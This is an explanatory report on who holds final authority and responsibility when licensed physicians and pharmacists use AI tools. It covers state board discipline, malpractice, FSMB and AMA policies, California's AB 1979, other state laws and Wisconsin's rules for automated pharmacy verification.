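# Who has the final say when licensed professionals use AI: the rules for medicine, pharmacy, engineering and teaching

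## What a professional licence makes a person answer for

A professional licence is a government's permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. Physicians and pharmacists need one, and so do engineers who offer their services to the public and most teachers in state schools. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does parts of this work, such as proposing diagnoses and doses, screening prescriptions, drafting designs and marking essays. The bodies that license physicians, pharmacists and engineers mostly say that AI may advise, but a licensed person must decide and answer for the result. Teachers have a looser version of that duty. Law much older than these AI tools determines what answering for the result means in practice, and in the United States most of it is state law.

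### The board and its procedure

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the association of the American boards that license physicians. Its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes practising medicine as a privilege that the people of a state grant through their elected representatives, not an inherent right. Each state has a statute, usually called the Medical Practice Act, that defines the practice of medicine and empowers a board to grant licences, set conduct rules and discipline licensees. Pharmacists, engineers and teachers answer to other boards or agencies under other statutes.

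Most medical board members are volunteer physicians, and the governor appoints most members. Nearly all boards now also have some members from outside the profession. According to its *About the Board*, the North Carolina Medical Board has thirteen members, including eight physicians, a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner and three members of the public with no financial or professional interest in health care. A physician who has misused an AI tool would therefore answer for it mainly to other physicians.

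A case usually starts with a complaint. FSMB's *Information For Consumers* puts the number boards receive at hundreds to thousands a year, based on what boards reported in 2020. The most common allegation is that a physician departed from the accepted standard of care, for instance by prescribing the wrong medicine. Staff check whether the board has jurisdiction and how urgent the matter is. Investigators then collect records and accounts, notify the physician, and may ask an expert in the same specialty to review the care. The board can close the case, send a letter of concern or order a competency evaluation if the lapse is minor. If it is serious, the board files formal charges and, unless the two sides settle, holds a hearing with evidence and witnesses. The board can suspend the licence before hearing the case if the public is in immediate danger.

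FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists sanctions ranging from a reprimand, a fine or compulsory training, through probation and restrictions (such as losing the right to prescribe), to suspension and revocation of the licence. Disciplinary findings go on the public record, and boards share them with one another so that a physician cannot hide them by moving to another state.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Disciplinary Authority*, the section of state law on disciplining physicians, also protects the accused. A board member needs a second member's agreement to start an investigation, and the board must finish within six months or explain the delay in writing. Before it acts on poor care, the board must, where practical, consult a licensee who knows the same methods of treatment. To suspend or revoke a licence for poor care, it must find "by the greater weight of the evidence" that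 the care fell short, which means more likely than not and is a much lower standard than the criminal one.

### Discipline, malpractice and the employer

Discipline is the state's case against a licensee. It ends in a sanction on the licence, but even revocation by the board does not compensate the patient. Malpractice is professional negligence, for which the injured person sues for damages and must show that the professional's poor care caused harm. A court that awards damages does not take away the licence.

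Disciplinary cases and malpractice suits both commonly depend on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would do in the same circumstances. A patient who wasn't hurt has no malpractice case, but a board can still discipline the professional for a near miss. In North Carolina a physician commits unprofessional conduct by departing from accepted practice "irrespective of whether or not a patient is injured thereby". In the case summarised in Lexplug's *In Re Guess*, the state's supreme court held that the board need not show even potential harm. The legislature later softened this for experimental and nontraditional therapies, where the board must now show extra risk or a lack of effect. The Kansas State Board of Healing Arts, which licenses that state's physicians, also stated in older guidelines that injury is not an element of professional incompetency,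 though the likelihood of harm commonly affects the sanction.

The two systems overlap. In Kansas, a malpractice judgment can be grounds for discipline, and some boards open an investigation once a physician has settled a certain number of claims. FSMB warns against reading too much into such numbers, because insurers sometimes settle for reasons unrelated to fault. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* explains that boards and hospitals must also report certain adverse actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that also receives reports from malpractice insurers.

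A hospital can retrain a physician, withdraw the right to treat patients there or end the contract. It doesn't need a finding from a board or a court, but it must comply with its contracts, its bylaws and employment law. The physician keeps the licence and may work elsewhere. But the same event can easily lead to action by both the employer and the licensing board. In the Maryland case *Edward Cornfeld v. State Board of Physicians*, reproduced by FindLaw, a surgeon left a patient under anaesthesia and unattended in the operating room. The board suspended his licence for that and for misleading both a hospital investigator and the board about who had chosen the wrong settings on a surgical instrument that had no AI in it.

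### Who decides, and how a check can fail

Final authority is the power and duty to accept, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. When a licensee holds this authority, the AI is decision support, meaning software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation but does not act on it. An autonomous decision takes effect before any licensee has reviewed it. The distinction depends on when the review happens and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A program that drafts prescriptions is decision support if a physician must sign each one before the pharmacy can fill it. Without that requirement, the same program would be making autonomous decisions, even with the same error rate.

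A professional's signature offers little protection if they have not checked the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the professional acts on a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, the professional misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, since there is nothing on the screen to question, but boards do not excuse a professional because the software flagged nothing. Under the North Carolina Medical Board's guideline *Documentation* (2018, amended January 2026), a licensee may not blame an electronic record system for failing to recommend a test or prompt a follow-up.

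### Which texts can cost someone a licence

Rules about AI reach professionals in documents that look much alike and differ greatly in force.

**Statute.** The highest authority is an act of the legislature, which creates the licensing board, lists the grounds for discipline and fixes the available sanctions. Few of the grounds mention technology, but broad ones such as "departure from accepted practice" already cover careless use of AI. Some legislators want a more specific rule. A California bill, AB 1979, would bar the organisations it covers from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. The Medical Board of California (2026) had the bill on its agenda in August.

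**Board rule.** Many boards can make rules under powers the legislature has delegated to them. These rules bind licensees, and breaking one is usually a ground for discipline in itself. They can also bind the board. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Violations and Penalties*, for example, the board "shall" choose a penalty within the range the rule sets for each violation.

A **board guideline** is a board's published view of what the law already requires, under titles such as "policy" or "position statement". The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), which leaves licensees responsible for any care decision that AI has influenced, appears to be one. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* (1999) gives the fullest account of what such a text can do. Under its 2021 wording, which the board amended again in 2025, a position statement interprets existing law and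 creates no new standard, but the board's staff use it as a benchmark when they investigate, prosecute and settle cases. The board may also enforce a standard on which it has published nothing.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) drafts model policies for its member boards to copy. In April 2024 it adopted one on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which it presented as recommended best practice. The policy does not bind physicians until a board or legislature adopts it. North Carolina's board has taken it up in its 2026 guideline, where the paragraph on AI repeats FSMB's wording almost sentence for sentence.

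**Ethics opinion.** A professional society such as the American Medical Association (AMA), which physicians join by choice, can expel members but has no power over their licence.

A professional can lose a licence directly only under a statute or a board rule. The Kansas State Board of Healing Arts' *Guidelines for the Imposition of Disciplinary Sanctions* state that they lack "the force and effect of law" and that the board's power to punish comes exclusively from statutes, regulations and case law. Non-binding texts help a board decide what the binding ones mean. A physician who ignored a guideline on AI would face a charge of departing from the standard of care, and the guideline would indicate what the board thinks that standard requires.

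The order at the bottom of the ranking is not clear-cut. North Carolina's statute makes departing from "the ethics of the medical profession" a ground for discipline, and the model practice act in FSMB's *Report of the Board of Directors*, which went to the federation's delegates in 2021, does the same for breaches of any national code of ethics that the state medical board acknowledges. In a state with such a clause, a private society's opinion may affect a licence more directly than FSMB's policy does.

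### A dose ten times too high

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should have 5. The physician orders 50, a pharmacist checks and approves the order, a nurse gives the drug, and it injures the patient. The physician has made a commission error by following the wrong recommendation. If the pharmacy's own software raised no alert, and the pharmacist took that to mean the order was safe, the pharmacist has made an omission error. Several proceedings can follow, and none rules out the others.

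| Proceeding | Who brings it, and against whom | What they must show | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical board discipline | The state, against the physician | The order departed from the standard of care; in North Carolina, no injury needed | Anything from a letter of concern to revocation |
| Pharmacy board discipline | The state, against the pharmacist | The check breached the state's pharmacy statute or rules | A sanction on the pharmacist's licence |
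| Nursing board discipline | The state, against the nurse | Giving the dose was negligent or below nursing standards; in North Carolina, no injury needed | A sanction on the nurse's licence |
| Malpractice suit | The patient, against the physician, the pharmacist, the nurse and possibly their employer | Care fell below the standard and caused the injury | Damages |
| Claim against the software maker | The patient, against the company | Typically, a defect or carelessness in the tool caused the injury | Damages |
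| Employer's action | The hospital, against its staff | Whatever contracts, bylaws and employment law require | Retraining, lost privileges or dismissal |

Each licensee answers for their own step. A physician remains responsible after the pharmacist approves an order, because the medical board judges the physician by what a competent physician would have ordered. The pharmacist likewise remains responsible after the physician signs it. *GS 90-171.37*, North Carolina's nursing statute, allows a nurse's negligence to count as unfitness even if no one can establish an actual injury.

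Under FSMB's model act, a medical board can discipline a physician for a single negligent departure from the standard of care. In Kansas's non-binding table of common sanctions, the range goes up to revocation for gross negligence or a lack of skill that endangers patients. For a generally safe physician who was careless, it runs from no formal discipline to temporary limits on practice. A physician with a clean record who missed one tenfold error would probably argue for the milder range. That argument would be much weaker for a physician who had been signing the tool's recommendations unread for months.

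The company that made the tool does not appear in the disciplinary rows because medical boards have authority over the physicians who use a tool but, as FSMB acknowledges in its AI policy, not over the tool itself. The patient may sue the company, but the law on such claims is far less settled than the law on claims against physicians.

If the nurse instead notices the dose and does not give the drug, nobody is hurt, so there is no basis for the malpractice suit or the claim against the company. The medical board could still discipline the physician for the order, and the hospital could still act against both the physician and the pharmacist. But the board might never hear of the order, because boards rely on complaints and reports, and a patient who never received the drug has little reason to complain.

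### Three views of who should answer

One view, broadly FSMB's, is that the licensee should both make the decision and answer for it, with AI as a tool like any other. A second is that employers and software makers should answer too. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that his organisation believes in "shared liability", and Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, pointed to developers and to hospitals that implement AI poorly. The third is that the law should let AI make some decisions alone, at least where a licensee's review adds delay and cost without making the result safer.

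## The case for the physician's final word, and the medical rules that require it

FSMB and the AMA both hold that a physician should have the final word on a patient's care, however much software contributed to the decision. Part of their case is that a licensing board can revoke a physician's licence or order retraining but has no comparable power over a program. If physicians could answer a complaint by blaming the software, the board would have nobody to discipline. California law rests on the same idea and allows only a natural person with a licence to practise medicine. AI therefore may not diagnose or treat a patient there, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

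This argument depends on the present design of the boards. A legislature could create an agency with power to suspend an AI program or fine the company that runs it, and patients would then have somewhere else to complain. FSMB appears to expect pressure for this kind of change. Its 2024 policy advises boards to examine how their state defines the practice of medicine, so that they keep oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

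Another argument for the physician's final word is that physicians know their patients. When the AMA announced its June 2026 policies, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". A record may not show that a patient lives alone, or that she stopped an earlier drug because it made her dizzy. A physician who knows these things can explain why the usual treatment is wrong for her. A program often can't reliably explain its own reasoning. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) quotes a report by the AMA's science council that lists opaque reasoning among the unsolved problems, along with confabulation, in which a generative model states something false as fact.

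The strength of this argument depends on the setting. A family doctor may have known the patient for years, while a radiologist usually has a scan and a short referral. The Medical Board of California notes that state law permits diagnosis and treatment without live contact if that meets the standard of care. In such cases the physician may have no more information about the patient than the software has, but can still call to find out more.

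The last argument is about consent. A patient must understand the diagnosis, the options and their risks before agreeing to treatment. FSMB calls this process a dialogue and a shared decision, which an AI-generated list of risks cannot replace. AI may help, but the physician must be able to explain the diagnosis and the options without it. Better software weakens this argument somewhat, since a chatbot can already answer a patient's questions at length. FSMB could reply that the patient is making an agreement with a person who will be held responsible for it, but that repeats the argument about accountability.

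### What the AMA wants

The AMA represents physicians, who have an obvious interest in keeping decisions in physicians' hands. Its June 2026 policies are more accommodating than that interest might suggest, since delegates did not call for a ban on AI that acts by itself. Henry reports that they told the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. The laws would also require the tools to preserve continuity of care, have auditable data on their safety and efficacy, and comply with rules on matters such as liability and documentation. The delegates also asked for a study of licensing AI for clinical functions. After the meeting, Whyte wrote a newspaper article on Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing.

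The phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" is ambiguous. A physician might direct a tool to renew a patient's blood pressure medicine for a year and never see the individual renewals. Each renewal would be an autonomous decision, yet the physician would arguably have directed it.

Some members wanted to go further. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, proposed that the AMA draft model laws to keep AI from prescribing in a physician's place and to stop FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI. Her proposal reprints the AMA's standing policy that, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be able to override the AI, meaning a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without it. The policy also calls for the physician's judgment to come earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm grows.

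A family doctor who can't interpret retinal scans would therefore not qualify as the reviewer of an AI that reads them. The definition protects patients from a reviewer who can't tell when the AI is wrong. It also rules out one of the more attractive uses of AI, bringing specialist skills to places without specialists.

FSMB and the AMA agree about who should decide but disagree about who should be accountable. FSMB would hold the physician accountable for any harm that results from using AI. Under the standing AMA policy that Tyroch reprints, physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. The AMA would also make developers of autonomous systems accept liability for those systems' failures. It would therefore let the licensee decide without making the licensee answer for every harm, which fits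 Ehrenfeld's phrase "shared liability".

### What FSMB asks of physicians

FSMB's policy is not binding in itself. But Amy Joseph and Jeremy Sherer of the law firm Orrick recommend it on JD Supra as a guide to how boards are likely to think, because the committee that wrote it included representatives of nine boards. The policy's premise is that a new tool doesn't change a physician's responsibilities, though it may change how the physician meets them.

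FSMB says physicians should know enough about an AI tool's design, training data and outputs to judge how reliable it is and to spot bias. Few physicians could find all this out alone, and a developer may treat some of it as a trade secret. FSMB therefore asks hospitals that select AI tools to educate physicians about them, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. In California the duty should soon become easier to meet. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), SB 503 will require developers, from January 2027, to document the training data, performance and foreseeable risks of clinical AI for the organisations that deploy it.

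A physician who follows the AI's recommendation should have a reason for doing so. FSMB warns that adopting it without one may breach the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". The physician who ordered 50 milligrams because the tool recommended it could not justify the order, and neither could a physician who ordered the correct 5 milligrams for the same reason. But nobody is likely to complain about the second physician, so boards will mostly enforce this duty after something has gone wrong.

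A physician who departs from the recommendation should record why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. The physician cannot simply ignore the output, because the record must show how the physician used it or will use it. This requirement is reasonable for a tool that proposes one diagnosis per patient, but it would mean a lot of writing for a tool that produces dozens of alerts a day, and FSMB does not say how much a busy physician may abbreviate.

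Some tools are "black boxes", whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. FSMB does not want boards to ban them, because they may benefit patients greatly. It expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. Only the explanation protects the patient, and giving it is ordinary medicine. A physician can justify a dose from the patient's weight, kidney function and the prescribing literature without knowing anything about the software. The interpretation is harder to give. If even the developers can't trace how a model arrived at an answer, the physician's interpretation will be an educated guess, and a plausible guess could make a bad recommendation look better founded than it is.

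FSMB recommends that physicians obtain consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, explain when and how they use it, and describe its capabilities and limits. It also asks boards to write disclosure guidelines that avoid unnecessary paperwork. These two aims conflict in a hospital where software monitors every inpatient in the background. The AMA's standing policy calls for more disclosure when the risk of harm is greater. California's Medical Practice Act contains no general duty to notify patients about AI. A separate California statute, AB 3030 of 2024, requires messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human.

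Physicians should also review any records that AI writes for them. Hospitals and practices increasingly use AI scribes to draft consultation notes, and a mistake in a note can mislead everyone who treats the patient afterwards. Inadequate record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state medical boards from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB).

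How strictly these duties apply depends on the tool. FSMB wants boards to look harder at a physician's use of AI as the AI's function comes closer to the practice of medicine, because the risk to patients generally rises with it. Joseph and Sherer summarise its chart as placing administrative tasks at the low end and clinical decision support at the high end, with chatbots and talk therapy slightly below clinical decision support. Awkwardly, this means boards examine physicians more closely as software does more of their job, even though the physicians may be contributing less. FSMB's supporters can answer that the scrutiny gives physicians a reason to stay involved, but this assumes that physicians have the time and information to do so.

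### Is overruling harder than agreeing?

One sentence in the policy is hard to reconcile with the rest. FSMB writes that a physician's reason for disagreeing with the AI should generally be that following its recommendation "would not uphold the standard of care". This causes no difficulty in the dosing case, where a physician who orders 5 milligrams when the AI recommended 50 can truthfully say that 50 would have been a dangerous overdose.

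But medicine often offers more than one acceptable treatment. Suppose the AI recommends one of two standard drugs for high blood pressure, and the physician prefers the other because the patient took it before and did well. The physician cannot honestly claim that the AI's choice would have breached the standard of care. A physician who changed the plan because the patient heard the options and wanted something else could not claim that either, even though FSMB's section on consent calls for that conversation. Read literally, the sentence makes the AI's recommendation the default, because a physician who rejects it is expected to show that it was substandard, while one who accepts it needs only a rationale.

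FSMB's sentence can be read more mildly, since it says "generally" and FSMB requires reasons and documentation from physicians who agree with the software as well as from those who don't. FSMB also had some reason to worry about careless disagreement, because a physician who rejects good advice out of habit can injure a patient, just as one who accepts bad advice can. The sentence also has limited legal effect. A board that charges a physician with poor care must show a departure from the standard of care, and choosing an accepted treatment is not a departure, even if the software recommended something else.

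The more likely effect is on physicians' behaviour. Agreeing with the AI may take one click, while disagreeing takes a written explanation that a board or a patient's lawyer can later read. A physician who is short of time and has been told that disagreement needs an especially good reason will probably let some doubtful recommendations through. That is a poor result for a policy under which failing to apply human judgment is a breach of duty. FSMB's passage on black boxes contains a better test, under which the physician explains why following *or* ignoring the output meets the standard of care. Using that test throughout would still catch the physician who overrides good advice for no reason.

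An employer can also discourage workers from disagreeing with AI. California's legislature passed AB 2575, which would have barred retaliation against workers who used their professional judgment in deciding whether to rely on clinical AI. Holland & Knight reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He called one of its standards of evidence impractical and objected that the state's labor commissioner, who would have heard the complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care.

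### What California's AB 1979 requires

AB 1979 was still a bill when the Medical Board of California discussed it in August 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Unlike FSMB's policy, it is binding law. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, and the offices of physicians and group practices.

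When AI informs a patient's care, these organisations must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The statute requires only that the provider be able to exercise such judgment, although Holland & Knight summarise it as a duty to ensure that the provider does so. A hospital would probably violate it by installing software that does not let physicians change an order, or by requiring them to approve more outputs at once than anyone could read. A hospital that gives physicians enough time and full control has probably complied even if some of them accept every recommendation unread, although the standard of care still applies to those physicians.

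The statute also forbids these organisations to use AI in two ways:

- AI may not direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A clinic could not, for instance, have software talk an unlicensed assistant through an examination that only a professional may perform. Trainees in a supervised programme may use such tools while they work towards a licence.
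- AI may not "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person.

The second prohibition comes closest in these rules to legally requiring that a human have final authority. But the section does not define "independently", so it is unclear whether the AI's work still counts as independent if a physician signs it without reading it. The ban also covers only functions that some other law reserves for licensees. AI may still send reminders, help patients find information and handle documentation that involves no professional judgment.

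This section of AB 1979 does not cover companies that offer medical chatbots directly to the public. Another part of the bill places such companies under California's medical confidentiality law but states that this does not make them health care providers for other purposes. California's older rule that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine could still be used against a chatbot that diagnoses and treats.

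Enforcement is modest. A physician who violates the section answers to the Medical Board of California or, for osteopathic physicians, their own board. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board may seek an injunction or restraining order. Boards also keep their existing powers. The new section does not contain the phrase "unprofessional conduct", although Holland & Knight describe violations that way. It also sets no fine for a hospital.

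### The provisions California dropped

Earlier drafts went further. A nurses' union sponsored the bill, and the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026) described the March version as a ban on using AI for health care activities that require a licensed professional's clinical judgment. After strong opposition, legislators removed the language against "replacing" professional judgment. The April draft instead required organisations to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving any decision based on one. It counted patient education and the handover of patients between professionals as clinical decisions. Each violation would also have been unfair competition, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

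None of those provisions survived. By July, the duty to ensure that a professional exercised judgment had become a duty to take reasonable steps to enable the professional to do so. The July text also included the ban on AI performing licensed functions independently, which the Medical Board of California had not listed among the April draft's provisions, so the bill was not weaker in every respect.

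Hospitals had objected that the stricter version would hold them responsible for something only the individual practitioner could control. The California Hospital Association called this an "accountability mismatch" and added that hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on the software that sorts patient records for them. The association has a point, since a hospital can't observe a physician's reasoning. But a hospital chooses the software and sets the workload, and the enacted wording roughly reflects this division by requiring the organisation to protect the conditions for judgment while the physician remains responsible for exercising it. The association was neutral on the amended bill, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

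The California Medical Association also opposed the April draft unless legislators amended it, and the California Radiological Society opposed it. Physicians' organisations can evidently support the physician's final word and still dislike a statute that dictates how physicians must exercise it. The medical board's staff called the draft's aim laudable but recommended no position, and by August the board was neutral.

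Mia Bonta, the legislator who wrote the bill, justified it by citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI model. The finding supports her worry about AI but is weaker support for her remedy, because clinicians who keep the ability to exercise judgment can still follow a bad recommendation. Bonta herself said that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

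### Other states

New Mexico's medical board has gone further in a written policy, without a new statute. The policy, which the board issued in November 2024 and revised in August 2025, allows AI to augment a licensee's clinical reasoning but not to replace it. Licensees should have a basic understanding of AI and be aware of its limits and biases, which is a lower standard of knowledge than FSMB's. The policy is stricter than FSMB's on disclosure, since patients "must be informed" when AI is part of their care and told what it does, how uncertain it is, and that the practitioner is responsible for the final decision.

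Under the policy, violations may lead to anything from a letter of concern to licence revocation. The board's power to impose these penalties comes from the state's Medical Practice Act. In the board's view, failing to understand or oversee AI properly "could constitute" unprofessional or dishonourable conduct under that Act. A physician who contested a charge would probably argue about the statute, not the policy. The board's use of "could" suggests that it knows this, and leaves it free to judge each case on its facts.

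In Georgia, *House Bill 887* (Thomas, 2024) would have barred health care decisions based solely on AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Georgia bill aims to restrict AI in healthcare*, it would also have required a person with authority to override the AI to review its decisions meaningfully, and the state medical board to write rules for disciplining physicians who broke its AI standards. LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024) records that the bill died in committee, so Georgia physicians have no duty under it. Joseph and Sherer wrongly reported in 2024 that Georgia had enacted it.

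Texas's SB 1188 of 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including to recommend a course of treatment, if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids the particular use. They must tell patients about the AI and review every record created with it to Texas Medical Board standards. These duties fall on the individual practitioner, whereas California's fall mainly on the organisation. These conditions do not separately require the practitioner to reach an independent judgment about the diagnosis, so in Texas that duty still comes from the ordinary standard of care.

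The AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care that year, but only a small fraction had become law by August. Several of the new laws, particularly those on mental health care and insurance, were stricter than Texas's rule on diagnosis.

| Measure (2025) | Where it applies | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Diagnosis and treatment recommendations | Practitioner discloses the AI and reviews the records it creates |
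| Illinois HB 1806 | Psychotherapy, but not by physicians | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions; a licensed professional must review and approve AI treatment plans |
| Nevada AB 406 | Mental and behavioural health care | AI may not provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurers' denials for lack of medical necessity | A medical director must review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
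| Nebraska LB 77 | Insurers' decisions on medical necessity | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas SB 815 | Reviews of whether care is covered | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even in part |

Arizona and Nebraska imposed on insurers much the same "solely" rule that California dropped for hospitals. The AMA draws a similar line in its June 2026 policies, which oppose AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage. Insurers and hospitals are probably treated differently because of who benefits from a fast decision. An insurer saves money when software denies a claim quickly, and the patient is harmed if the software is wrong. When AI helps a physician treat someone sooner, the patient may benefit from the speed, so a compulsory review can also harm the patient by delaying treatment.

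### The United Kingdom and Australia

Regulators in Britain and Australia reach a similar position through general professional standards. In its standards, *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, holds doctors personally accountable for their practice and expects them to be able to justify their decisions, whether or not they use AI.

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, which works with the national boards for medicine and other health professions, issued guidance on AI in 2024. It tells practitioners to apply human judgment to any AI output, even if the country's medical device regulator has approved the tool. The guidance mostly explains how the boards' existing codes of conduct apply. Under Australian law, a tribunal hearing a disciplinary case can admit a board's approved code as evidence of proper conduct.

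## The pharmacist's final check, and where a machine may already make it

The medical rules on AI mostly treat a physician's decision as a single act, but pharmacy law divides the process from prescription to patient into steps and specifies who may perform each one. A pharmacy board can therefore give one step to a machine and keep the rest for people, as the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board has done. Its conditions are in *Pharmacy Practice* (2024), a chapter of the state's administrative code that binds every pharmacist there.

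### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a physician sends a pharmacy an electronic prescription for an inhaler that combines mometasone, a steroid, with formoterol, which opens the airways.

**Data entry.** Someone, often a technician, enters the order into the dispensing system. In a real case described by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP, 2025), a technician entered mometasone alone, and the pharmacist noticed and corrected the error while verifying the prescription. Wisconsin makes a pharmacist responsible for trying to find out and record the patient's allergies, past drug reactions and chronic conditions, because the next step depends on them.

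In a drug utilization review, a pharmacist checks the order against the patient's record. Wisconsin's rule lists ten things to look for, including allergies, interactions, duplicate treatment, possible misuse, and whether the dose is reasonable for the patient's age and other characteristics. A pharmacist who finds a problem must take steps to resolve it, which often means calling the prescriber.

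**Filling.** A technician or a dispensing machine selects the package or counts the tablets, and the pharmacy labels the container.

No prescription may leave the pharmacy until someone has verified that the label and the product are correct, and a pharmacist has completed the drug utilization review.

The pharmacist must counsel patients who are new to the drug, whose treatment has changed or who ask for advice, and anyone else the pharmacist thinks needs it. Patients may refuse. The duty doesn't apply when a professional will administer the drug.

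These steps catch different mistakes. A barcode scanner typically compares the package with the order in the computer, so if the technician has entered the wrong inhaler, the scanner will approve it. The drug utilization review may also miss the error, because mometasone alone is a reasonable treatment for asthma. Somebody has to compare the entry with the original prescription to catch it. In the tenfold overdose discussed earlier, the entry, the label and the package would all match the physician's order, and only the drug utilization review is designed to find the mistake.

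### Why the last check belongs to a pharmacist

Wisconsin requires a pharmacist to do the drug utilization review and the counselling. The pharmacist must also check the label and the product, unless a specially qualified technician or an approved machine takes over part of that work.

Even a simple comparison is treated this way because of how pharmacy statutes define the profession. NABP's *Model Pharmacist Practice Act* (2026), which has no legal force until a state adopts it, includes "final verification" in its definition of dispensing, and includes dispensing in its definition of the practice of pharmacy. Under such a definition, a person who makes the last check is practising pharmacy, however little skill the comparison takes.

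In a community pharmacy, usually only the patient can catch a mistake that the final check misses, and the patient may not know what the tablets should look like. Wisconsin requires the prescription record to name the pharmacist responsible for each part of the check, so an investigator can find out who approved each part.

A pharmacist needs more than a licence to check whether a drug suits a patient. When one Wisconsin pharmacy does work for another, it may perform the drug utilization review only if the two share a computer system that contains the patient's medication record. Neither a pharmacist nor software could judge whether a new drug is safe for a patient without seeing what else the patient takes.

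### Wisconsin's exception

The exception applies to institutional pharmacies, which serve places such as hospitals, nursing homes and jails. Automated technology there may perform "product verification", a check that the drug, strength, formulation and expiry date are right. The machine must be inside a licensed pharmacy and use barcodes or another machine-readable technology. Wisconsin also lets pharmacists delegate product verification to trained technicians.

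| Condition | Automated technology | Verification technician |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Institutional pharmacies only | Institutional and community pharmacies |
| Test before use | At least 2,500 verifications with 99.8% accuracy; a pharmacist audits all of them | At least 500 verifications over five or more days with 99.8% accuracy; a pharmacist audits all of them |
| Packaging | The manufacturer's original package, or a repackaged drug whose labelling a pharmacist has ensured is correct | The source package meets a similar test |
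| Suitability | A pharmacist completes the drug utilization review before delivery | A pharmacist completes it before dispensing |
| Who sees the drug next | A person authorised to administer drugs at the institution | The same in institutions; in community pharmacies, a non-pharmacist must be able to check the drug, for instance from a description on the label |
| Later checks | A new test after a software upgrade, or after certain repairs and replacements | A pharmacist audits at least 5% of verifications and reviews accuracy every quarter |
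| Who accepts responsibility | The managing pharmacist and a named supervising pharmacist, in writing | The same |

The pharmacy must keep the signed acceptance of responsibility, the machine's accuracy results, and its maintenance and upgrade records for five years, and show them to the board on request.

The board lets a machine check whether a package contains the drug on the order. A pharmacist still decides whether the patient should receive that drug. Within its narrow task the machine decides on its own, because a package it approves can leave the pharmacy without a pharmacist having looked at it. This is easier to accept because the permission is limited to institutions, where a nurse or another authorised person handles the drug before the patient takes it. But a nurse who trusts the pharmacy may not check the drug carefully.

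The rule also separates deciding from being responsible, two duties that FSMB's policy for physicians keeps together. The supervising pharmacist is "responsible for the operations and outcomes" of the machine's verification but doesn't decide on any individual package. Read literally, the rule makes the pharmacist responsible for every wrong package the machine approves. But a board would probably focus on what the pharmacist could control: whether the machine passed its test, whether anyone maintained it, and whether staff used it only for eligible products.

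Wisconsin's rule on recording the final check was written for people and fits machines awkwardly. When automated technology completes part of the check, the current text requires the record to identify the "technician performing the check", although there may not have been one. The Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin suggested naming the supervising pharmacist instead. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board (2026) chose a more general phrase, "the individual responsible for each part of the final check". The amendment, still a draft in April 2026, doesn't specify who that individual is when a machine made the check, though the signed acceptance suggests it is the supervising pharmacist.

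### Would the rule suit AI?

Wisconsin's chapter does not mention AI. A camera with image-recognition software might count as "another machine-readable technology", but the packaging condition suggests the board had printed codes and labels in mind. In any case, the exception covers only institutions, so it would not apply to an AI that recognises loose tablets in a community pharmacy.

The accuracy test would also need improving. A machine can get five of 2,500 verifications wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%, and still pass. If staff had filled all but five of those orders correctly, a machine that approved every package without examining it would pass too. The rule doesn't require the pharmacy to include deliberate errors in the machine's test, although technicians' training must simulate at least two cases each of a wrong drug, a wrong strength and a wrong formulation. This gap is probably harmless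 for a barcode reader, whose workings are simple and well understood. It matters more for an image classifier, which could do well on common products but confuse two boxes that look almost identical.

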